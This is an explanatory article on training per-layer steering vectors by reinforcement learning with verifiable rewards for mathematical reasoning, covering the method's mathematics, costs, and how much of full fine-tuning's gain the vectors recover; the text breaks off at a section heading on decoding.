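# Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

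## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, steering vectors, and the claim under test

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. Researchers derived most early steering vectors from example prompts by a simple calculation. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues at the company T-Tech instead trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), they froze all the weights of a model, added one vector per layer, and adjusted only those vectors. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, accuracy came within seven percentage points of that from reinforcement learning on all the weights, and sometimes exceeded it. Sinii and colleagues later reported that the vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameter count of a model with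 8 billion parameters.

This matters for more than saving memory, because researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model a new reasoning skill or makes it use a skill it had already learned more often. At first sight, such a small change seems to be evidence that the model already had the skill.

### Layers, the residual stream and the choice of a token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each position in the text a transformer holds a hidden state, a vector of d numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that recurs below, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. Each layer computes

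Y = X + MHA(LN(X))
Z = Y + MLP(LN(Y))

where X holds the hidden states that enter the layer and Z those that leave it. LN is layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size. MHA, multi-head attention, moves information between positions, so that the state at one word can draw on earlier words. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

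The plus signs mean that attention and the MLP each add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A vector added to it after layer 10 becomes part of the input to layer 11 and, through the sum, to everything after it.

Behind the last layer sits the unembedding, a matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The product of the final hidden state with a token's row gives that token's score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

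p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different solution each time.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling changes test scores a good deal. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, before any reinforcement learning. Its average over six benchmarks was 24.8% with greedy decoding and 14.3% with sampling at temperature 1. Sampling probably scores lower because a solution runs to hundreds of tokens, and each draw could pick an improbable token that makes the rest of the solution go wrong. Reinforcement learning samples at temperature 1 during training, so it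 starts from the lower figure. A gain measured from that figure includes any improvement that comes only from sampling less erratically.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token over a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on prompts paired with good responses, so it tends to answer questions in the form the user asks for. This difference can greatly affect benchmark scores. On grade-school word problems, Sinii and colleagues measured 1.08% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 66.03% for the instruction-tuned version, counting an answer only if it was correct and inside a LaTeX box. Both versions share the same pretraining, so the lower score is very unlikely to reflect arithmetic ability alone.

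Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can start from either kind of model. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple program that checks the final answer.

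1. The training program takes a problem x with a known answer and lets the current model write N solutions, called rollouts, at temperature 1.
2. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout y and gives it a reward r(x,y), usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. The program computes the mean reward of the group, b(x), and subtracts it from each reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
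4. It adjusts the trainable parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The updated model then writes new rollouts for new problems. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues used 128 problems per step, with 16 rollouts for each problem.

Behind step 4 stands a formula known as the policy gradient. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces rollout y on problem x, and J for the expected reward. The direction in which the parameters should move is

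∇J = E[ a(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) ],  with a(x,y) = r(x,y) − b(x)

The expectation E is over problems and the model's own rollouts. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction that makes y more probable, and the advantage scales the step and sets its sign. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout reduces noise without changing the average direction, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one, which makes the expected value of ∇ log π zero. Without a baseline, training on a problem the model nearly always solves would push up every rollout about equally, and the model would learn little.

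Suppose four rollouts on the problem 17 × 24 give the final answers 408, 408, 398 and 418. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the two correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.5. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes the log-probability of a rollout as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a correct rollout gets the same push upwards, even those in a faulty step that didn't make the answer wrong. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero. The model therefore learns nothing in that round from a problem it fails in all N attempts, which is one reason to suspect that RLVR works with what the model can already do.

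Most work on steering vectors uses one of two variants of this scheme. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied the first, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), to language models. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other N − 1 rollouts from each rollout's reward, so in the example a correct rollout gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a wrong one gets −2/3. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the second, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both are 0.5 in the example, so a correct rollout gets +1 and a wrong one −1. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model.

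The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Sinii and colleagues name RLOO as their method but write the baseline as the mean over all N rollouts. This matters little because the two advantages differ only by the constant factor N/(N − 1), or 16/15 with 16 rollouts, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

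### Vectors by contrast and vectors by training

The older way to obtain a steering vector needs no training. A researcher collects prompts that show some behaviour and matching prompts that show its opposite, runs the model on both sets, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer. The vector is the difference of the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Adding v to the residual stream moves the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it moves the model away. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), a paper on social bias, used pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter, with the less stereotypical answer as the positive case. For reasoning, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues extracted directions from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, and used them to control how readily a model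 backtracks or expresses uncertainty. Researchers usually think such vectors strengthen a feature the network already computes.

A vector can also be trained by gradient descent. The network only adds the vector to the hidden state, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the vector's d numbers can be computed exactly as it is for a weight. Researchers can choose which loss to use. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained per-layer vectors to imitate a teacher, a copy of the same model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The T-Tech group had no teacher and used the RLVR reward itself. Contrastive prompts require the researcher to choose the behaviour in advance. Training on a reward for correct answers instead finds whatever shift raises accuracy, so the researcher has to investigate separately what that shift does.

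The usual baseline for parameter-efficient training is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two matrices whose shared inner dimension r is small; Sinii and colleagues used r = 4. The layer then computes Wh + BAh for an input h. LoRA has more parameters than a steering vector, but the more basic difference is that BAh changes with h, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers at every token of every problem.

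### Training sets and benchmarks

The experiments on trained vectors draw on a small stock of mathematics datasets.

| Name | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | Training and testing |
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions | Training and testing |
| DeepScaleR | About 40,000 mathematics problems with answers | Training |
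| AIME24, AIME25 | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 2024 and 2025, 30 problems a year | Testing |
| AMC23 | 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions of 2023 | Testing |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems held out from MATH | Testing; in one case also training |
| Minerva | University-level quantitative problems | Testing |
| OlympiadBench | Problems at the level of international olympiads | Testing |

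Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) are the exception for MATH-500. In *Label-free steering*, they trained a vector on the test problems without the answers. Papers give different sizes for the GSM8K training split. *Tulu 3* lists 7,473 problems, while Sinii and colleagues give 8,790.

One year of AIME is small enough that a single problem is worth 3.3 points, so a lucky run can look like progress. Sinii and colleagues therefore average 32 samples per problem on AIME and AMC23, and use one sample per problem on the larger sets.

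### Creating skill or bringing it out

The case that reinforcement learning creates reasoning rests largely on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without instruction tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the developers reported responses growing longer as scores rose. They also reported that at some point in training the model began to go back over what it had written, using phrases such as "wait", which they called an "aha moment". The model seemed to have learned to do this without being shown how, although *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions that its output was hard to read and tended to mix languages.

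The opposing view, which may be called the elicitation view, is that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more frequent and does not create new ones. An early sign came from the same company's *DeepSeekMath*, which reported that reinforcement learning improved a model's majority-vote answers over several samples but did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the main statement of the view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. They interpret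 these results to mean that the training shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already produce.

Later work has not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues for the elicitation view because RLVR changed the models' output distribution but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts and found that a non-trivial fraction became solvable during training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) still describes the question as under debate. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, since the effect of reinforcement learning depends on which complete solutions and component skills the base model starts with. That seems right to me, but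 it leaves open which case a given model and benchmark fall under.

Sinii and colleagues used steering vectors to test the elicitation view. They reasoned that if the ability is latent in the base model, steering the model in the right direction should be enough to bring it out, and they took the success of their vectors as support for that view. Their conclusion depends on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can amplify features the network already has but cannot create new ones. The abstract of the version they published in November 2025 omits the conclusion and refers instead to an upper bound on the number of parameters that reasoning training needs.

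Two questions therefore need separate answers. Does reinforcement learning create reasoning skill in a language model, or bring out skill the model learned in pretraining? And if a handful of constant vectors can recover most of the gain, what can we conclude about where the skill came from, beyond the fact that a small change was enough?

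## What a trained bias vector is and how it learns

Both questions turn on what a constant vector can do inside a network, so the exact form of the method matters. Write h_{l,t} for the hidden state that layer l produces at position t. Sinii and colleagues replace it with

h′_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + s_l

and pass h′ on to layer l + 1. The vector s_l has d numbers, one for each entry of the hidden state. It carries no index t, because the model adds the same s_l at every position of every problem, both in the problem text and in the solution it is writing. All the vectors start at zero, so the steered model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and training then changes the vectors and nothing else. They stay in place when the trained model takes a test.

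The number of parameters is the number of layers times d. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them, about 0.0016% of the model's total. Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers and a d of 3,584, has 100,352, which take up about 200 kilobytes at two bytes each. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues also trained a single vector at only one layer, which has 3,584 parameters for a Qwen model of this size.

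### How the reward reaches the vector

The policy gradient needs the derivative of log π(y|x) with respect to s_l. By the time of the update the model has already written the rollout y, so its tokens are fixed. The hidden state h_{l,t} comes from layer l and the layers before it, and s_l enters only afterwards. A small change in s_l therefore changes h′_{l,t} by exactly the same amount at every position, and the chain rule gives

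∂ log π(y|x) / ∂s_l = Σ_t g_{l,t},  with g_{l,t} = ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂h′_{l,t}

Here g_{l,t} is the direction in which the hidden state at position t would have to move to make the whole rollout more probable. Putting this into the policy gradient yields

∇J = E[ a(x,y) Σ_t g_{l,t} ]

where the gradient is now with respect to s_l. The sum includes the positions of the problem text. The reward does not depend on how well the model predicts that text, but the solution's tokens attend to it, so a shift there also changes the probability of the solution.

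The same vector is used at every position, so opposing gradients cancel. Suppose d is 2 and a rollout has two positions, with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their sum is (0, 2). The vector's first number stays the same because raising it would help at one position and hurt at the other, while its second number rises because that helps at both. With 128 problems and 16 rollouts each, one step sums over hundreds of thousands of positions, and the vector moves only in directions that help on balance across all of them.

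A weight matrix is less restricted than a bias vector. Suppose part of the network computes Wz_t + b from an input z_t, and let g_t now be the gradient at that part's output. The gradient for b is Σ_t g_t, and the gradient for W is Σ_t g_t z_tᵀ. Because each term in W's gradient also depends on the input z_t, W can learn to shift the output one way for one kind of token and the opposite way for another, whereas b is updated using only the sum of g_t over all tokens.

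At the last layer the gradient has a simple form, if we ignore the normalization before the unembedding. The state at position t then affects only the next token, y_{t+1}. With w_v for the unembedding row of token v,

g_t = (1/τ) [ w_{y_{t+1}} − Σ_v p_t(v) w_v ]

The first term is the row of the token the rollout used, and the second is the average of all rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. A correct rollout moves the vector towards the rows of the tokens it used, relative to that average, and a wrong rollout moves it away from them. Where the model gave the token a probability close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel. So the last-layer vector learns mainly from positions where the probability was spread over several tokens, and it picks up only the preferences that separate correct from wrong rollouts on many problems.

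The vectors also need much larger steps than ordinary weights do. Sinii and colleagues set the learning rate 25 to 200 times higher for the vectors than for full fine-tuning, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the vectors and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* they used Adam, a standard optimizer that changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. After 300 steps, a vector entry that started at zero could reach 0.06 at the higher rate but only about 0.0003 at the lower one, which is probably too small to matter. Full fine-tuning can work with such small changes because it changes billions of weights at once.

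### A bias on the MLP is the same vector

Vakada, Li and Ji describe the method differently in *Label-free steering*. They add a vector b to the output of each layer's MLP. With the layer equations from the first section,

Y + (MLP(LN(Y)) + b) = (Y + MLP(LN(Y))) + b = Z + b

The right-hand side is the layer's ordinary output plus a constant, so b and s_l are the same parameter with the same gradient. The literature therefore calls the method both steering and bias-only adaptation. In practice, the last matrix of each MLP, called the down-projection, gets a bias term, and only that term is trained. Vakada, Li and Ji used GRPO instead of RLOO, and rewarded agreement with the majority answer among the model's own rollouts instead of with known answers.

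The equality holds only at this point in the layer. A bias added earlier, to Y, would also enter the MLP and change its output. The equality also fails in an architecture that normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

### Why a constant has different effects in different contexts

It may seem that a vector that ignores its input can only do something crude, such as making one word more common everywhere. The softmax already prevents this. Suppose a last-layer vector raises the logit of one token by 3 at every position and leaves the other logits alone. At temperature 1, a token that had probability p now has

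p′ = e³p / (1 − p + e³p)

Since e³ is about 20, the odds of the token rise twentyfold everywhere, but the change in probability depends on where it started.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | +0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | +0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | +0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | +0.01 |

The vector makes a plausible second choice the likely continuation, but a token that makes no sense in its context stays very rare. It therefore changes which token is most likely only where the frozen network already gives the top candidates similar probabilities. Sinii and colleagues make the same point about their last-layer vectors.

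A vector added in an earlier layer also passes through all the later computation, starting with normalization. Normalization fixes the size of each hidden state, so the vector's effect depends on how far it turns the state. A vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees, but the same vector turns a state of length 50 by only about 6 degrees. Normalization can therefore weaken a vector considerably. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single vectors at two neighbouring late layers did much worse than those at the layers around them. Sinii and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding the vector just after the next layer's normalization instead of before it.

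The MLP makes the vector's effect depend more strongly on context. Suppose a unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the vector raises the input by 2. An input of −5 becomes −3 and the output stays at zero, but an input of −1 becomes +1 and the unit now outputs 1. The MLPs in Llama and Qwen use a smoother function with a gate, but the effect of a fixed shift still depends on the input it is added to.

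Attention computes a weighted average of value vectors from earlier positions, with weights that sum to one. Sinii and colleagues show that when the vector adds a constant to every value, the average therefore shifts by that same constant, whatever the weights are (their proof leaves out normalization). But the vector also shifts the queries and keys that set the weights. A shifted query gives more weight to earlier positions whose keys point in a certain direction, and which positions those are depends on the text.

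The clearest evidence that constant vectors can have a large effect comes from image generation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that others had trained by reinforcement learning. For each one, they froze the base model and fitted constant vectors so that its outputs matched those of the trained version. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. One of the six models had learned to render the words each prompt asks for, and the vectors contained no information about those words, which differ from prompt to prompt.

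They then traced how this works in one base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they let the image positions attend to the text representations of the unsteered model and changed nothing else, most of the gain disappeared. The constant had changed how the network processed the prompt, so its effect depended on the prompt. Unlike the vectors for language models, these can differ between early and late stages of generating an image, but a single set for all stages did nearly as well. The result shows that a gain can be specific to each input without any new trained part that reads the input. It does not show whether language models solve mathematics problems in the same way.

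### How the method differs from its relatives

Several other methods train a small number of parameters around a frozen network. They differ in where they act and in whether the term they add depends on the input.

| Method | What it trains | Does the direct change depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained steering vector | One new vector after each layer | No |
| Contrastive steering vector | Nothing; an average of recorded states | No |
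| BitFit | Bias terms already in the network | No, at each bias |
| Prompt tuning | Extra vectors placed before the input text | Yes, through attention |
| Prefix tuning | Extra keys and values in the attention layers | Yes, through attention |
| ReFT | A small function of the hidden state | Yes |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to weight matrices | Yes |

BitFit is the method most similar to training a steering vector. *BitFit* (2021) trained the existing bias terms of BERT, an early transformer for classifying text, along with a new output layer for each task. The biases made up 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller BERT model and 0.08% in the larger. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) lists these biases as part of the query, key and value projections, the layer normalization and the feed-forward parts. BitFit can therefore change attention directly within a layer, whereas a steering vector does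 not affect attention until the next layer.

Many newer models have few or no bias terms for BitFit to train. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of efficient fine-tuning, notes that LLaMA has none, so bias-only adaptation has to add them. It also reports that BitFit performs much worse than full fine-tuning in models with more than a billion parameters, which gave some reason to doubt that steering vectors would work for reasoning. But the earlier comparisons mostly trained models on example answers, and a model may need to absorb more to reproduce given texts than to raise the success rate of its own attempts.

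Prompt tuning and prefix tuning leave the hidden states alone and give the model something extra to attend to. If a prefix consists of one learned key with a value vector v, the output of an attention head changes from o_t to

(1 − α_t) o_t + α_t v

where α_t is the share of attention that position t gives to the prefix. The learned value is constant, but the network decides anew at each position how much of it to use. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* cites earlier work in which one learned prompt token recovered only 7% to 32% of the gain on several of the same image models. One token is much smaller than the 188 vectors Meral and colleagues used there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the constant enters.

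ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, acts on the hidden state itself. It computes a low-rank function of h, which includes a bias, and adds the result to h. If only the bias remains, ReFT becomes a steering vector. For one of their baselines, Vakada, Li and Ji removed the bias and kept the rest:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h)

When W₁ and W₂ have rank one, W₁h is a single number that measures how much of some feature the state contains. The model then adds a fixed direction scaled by that number.

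LoRA of rank one has nearly the same form. It adds b(a·z), a fixed direction b times a weight that depends on the input z, so Meral and colleagues describe it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The weight can be large at one token, zero at the next and negative at a third. In the main comparison on GSM8K and MATH, Sinii and colleagues attached LoRA to the down-projection of each MLP, the same place where a bias would go:

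h′ = h + BA h_MLP

Here h_MLP is the MLP's inner state, which has 14,336 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. At rank 4, LoRA has about 2.4 million parameters, 18 times as many as the vectors. LoRA scored higher than the vectors in most of these runs, and Sinii and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the vectors add the same value at every token. The cancellation in the gradient fits that explanation, but LoRA's extra parameters could also account for some of the difference.

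Contrastive vectors differ from trained ones only in how researchers find them, but the method can affect how well the vectors work even when the contrast is ideal. Besides fitting vectors, Meral and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between each reinforcement-trained image model and its base model. Adding that average recovered 21.5% of the gain in rendering text, while the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. For composing the right objects in an image, the average recovered 12.2% and the fitted vectors 95.9%. The averages recovered more of the gain, 61% to 71%, on three models trained towards human preferences.

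For text rendering, the component of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the average kept 96% of their gain. The average measures how far the states moved in each direction, but a large movement may affect the output less than a small one. Gradient descent accounts for the effect on the output because it works backwards from there. A contrastive vector's failure to improve reasoning is therefore weak evidence that no constant vector could improve it.

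### What training costs

Freezing the weights saves memory because Adam keeps two running averages for every trainable parameter. In the version of the bias-only paper presented at EMNLP in November 2025, Sinii and colleagues report 7.5 GB of optimizer memory for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and 128 KB for steering. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 7.1 GB and 98 KB. These figures work out to one byte per parameter, but two averages at the usual four bytes each would take eight. Splitting the optimizer state across eight GPUs would explain the difference. Either way, full fine-tuning of the Llama model takes about 60,000 times as much optimizer memory as steering.

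The second saving is in communication. Reinforcement learning programs often generate rollouts with a separate inference engine that holds its own copy of the model, so the trainer has to send it the new weights after every update. With steering, the trainer sends only the vectors. *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues on the same work, reports that this broadcast took 5.32 seconds per step for the full Llama model and 0.07 seconds for the vectors.

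The EMNLP paper lists the same two broadcast times in a table under the heading "per-step time". They don't cover a whole training step, which generates thousands of solutions and can't finish in 0.07 seconds. The paper's "overall time", 27.8 minutes against 0.36 minutes, is the broadcast time multiplied by 314 steps, or one pass through DeepScaleR. The poster rounds the first figure to 28 minutes and gives the second as 22 seconds.

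Half an hour is a modest saving for these runs, since Sinii and colleagues report training times on GSM8K and MATH of roughly 2.5 to 120 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, depending on the model. Steering still requires the largest parts of the computation. The model has to generate every rollout in full, and the gradient has to pass back through nearly the whole network to reach the vector in the first layer. In a linear layer, the forward pass, the gradient for the input and the gradient for the weights each take about the same amount of arithmetic. Steering avoids only the gradient for the weights, which is about a third of the work in an update, and it doesn't reduce the work in sampling.

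Vakada, Li and Ji nevertheless measured a much larger difference. Their bias-only runs took 4.45 to 4.95 GPU-hours on a single GH200 processor, while full fine-tuning took 79 to 82 GPU-hours on four. Arithmetic alone cannot explain a factor of 16 or more. The gradients and optimizer state for 7.6 billion parameters take up tens of gigabytes beyond the model itself, so the full run had to divide the model among four processors that constantly exchange data. Full fine-tuning took about 20 hours of elapsed time, and bias-only training took about 5. For a group with one GPU, the main benefit is probably that bias-only training fits in memory at all, although activations and rollouts still take up most of the memory at its peak.

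## How much of the gain the vectors recover

Cheap training is useful only if the trained model solves nearly as many problems. To compare vectors with full fine-tuning we need three scores on the same test: B for the base model before training, V for the base model with trained vectors, and F for the model after full fine-tuning. The recovery fraction, the share of the gain that the vectors recover, is

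R = (V − B) / (F − B) = 1 − (F − V) / (F − B)

Sinii and colleagues mostly report the difference between V and F in percentage points. The fractions below follow from their scores.

The right-hand form shows that R depends on both the base score and the vectors. A shortfall of 5 points is 6% of a gain of 80 points but 50% of a gain of 10. Anything that lowers the base model's score, such as an unsuitable prompt, therefore raises R without making the vectors better.

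### Training on GSM8K and MATH

Sinii and colleagues ran their first experiment, published in May 2025, on four models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematics version Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model separately on GSM8K and on MATH, then tested each resulting model on 500 problems from each dataset, so half of the scores measure how well training on one dataset carries over to the other. Every score is an average over eight solutions per problem. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with rank-4 LoRA.

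| Trained on / tested on | Model | Base | Vectors | LoRA | Full | R, vectors | R, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K / GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 | 94% | 97% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 | 88% | 98% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 | 92% | 97% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 | 100% | 91% |
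| GSM8K / MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 48.69 | 49.32 | 40.78 | 120% | 122% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 61.79 | 64.31 | 65.95 | 89% | 96% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 22.81 | 19.28 | 16.86 | 137% | 115% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 48.51 | 49.04 | 46.65 | 113% | 117% |
| MATH / MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 44.48 | 116% | 121% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 70.44 | 88% | 97% |
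| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 27.39 | 80% | 88% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 52.39 | 92% | 90% |
| MATH / GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 69.56 | 72.53 | 68.57 | 101% | 106% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 76.41 | 81.88 | 82.56 | 88% | 99% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 45.24 | 52.52 | 52.12 | 87% | 101% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 84.02 | 85.06 | 85.03 | 95% | 100% |

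When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is trained and tested on GSM8K, steering vectors raise its accuracy from 29.26% to 79.89%, and full fine-tuning raises it to 86.49%. The vectors therefore recover 50.63 of the 57.23 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 88%. The fraction is 88% or 89% for this model's other three combinations of training and test set. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, it ranges from 80% to 137%, with a median of 93%. The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five combinations, tie in one and fall short in ten, by at most 6.9 points.

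A fraction above 100% is surprising because full fine-tuning trains far more parameters than the vectors have and should do at least as well. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters acts as regularization, keeping the model from adapting too closely to the training problems. That fits three of the five cases, in which the models were trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. Full fine-tuning could teach a model habits that suit only grade-school problems, and the vectors may have too few parameters to encode them.

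Regularization is a less convincing explanation for the result on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was trained and tested on MATH. Full fine-tuning reached 44.48%, against 51.39% for the vectors and 53.68% for LoRA. Since both smaller methods did so much better on the kind of problem all three had trained on, the full fine-tuning run was probably badly tuned. If a better run had reached LoRA's score, the vectors would have recovered 96% instead of 116%.

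Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. It also isn't entirely clear which settings produced these scores, because the May paper and the appendix to the EMNLP version give the same scores to the second decimal place but list different settings. For full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the May paper lists a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 128 rollouts per problem, while the appendix lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 64.

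In the scores Sinii and colleagues report, LoRA reached the level of full fine-tuning in only two of the ten combinations where the vectors fell short, although they write that it always closes the remaining gap. Llama-3.1-8B, trained and tested on MATH, scored 24.32% with LoRA and 27.39% with full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned Llama did slightly worse with LoRA than with vectors on the same data.

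LoRA cut the average shortfall in those ten combinations from 4.8 points to 1.4. Sinii and colleagues give no error estimates for these scores. With 500 test problems, each score is uncertain by roughly one to two points, and a second training run could change it by more. A single gap of 3 points is therefore weak evidence, but a reduction in nine of ten combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

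### Larger models and harder tests

For the EMNLP version, Sinii and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR and added three larger models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They tested all seven models on AIME24, AIME25, AMC23, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, and they give the average over the six benchmarks in their poster.

| Model | Base | Vectors | Full | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
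| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

In six of the seven models, the vectors came within one point of full fine-tuning, and they show no sign of falling behind as models grow, up to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they recovered 88% or 89% of the gain throughout the first experiment and 102% in this one. The new training data may suit the vectors better, or the full fine-tuning run may have been weaker this time. We can't tell which from the scores, because both the training data and the tests changed.

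The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, at 68%. Its total gain is only 7.6 points, so a one-point change in the vectors' score would move R by 13 percentage points. But the same model recovered 92% when trained and tested on GSM8K. One likely reason for the difference is that the model fails most problems at this level. As the first section explained, a problem that the model fails on every attempt contributes nothing to the update. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, reports that matching the difficulty of the training data to the model's ability is critical. A shortage of useful problems would also hold back full fine-tuning, which reached only 11.5%.

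Similarly, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that reinforcement learning on all the weights barely improved a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The same reinforcement learning helped much more after further pretraining on mathematical text. The small gain in Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be due more to its pretraining than to the method, although that doesn't explain why the vectors recovered a smaller share of that gain.

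R also compares the vectors with T-Tech's own full fine-tuning, which may not be the best possible. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME24, or 13 of the 30 problems. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues report 30.0% on that test for full fine-tuning of the same model and 18.9% for the vectors. AIME24 has too few problems to rank methods, but a stronger full fine-tuning run would lower R.

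Sinii and colleagues state in their EMNLP abstract that the vectors match the accuracy of fully trained models, and on their poster that training them "doesn't change reasoning quality". In 2025 the abstract of *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also claimed that the vectors can match full fine-tuning. The February 2026 version claims only "a large portion" of its performance. The older wording fits six of the seven averages above, but the newer wording is safer given the result for Llama-3.1-8B and the effect of the decoding method.

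### The effect of decoding

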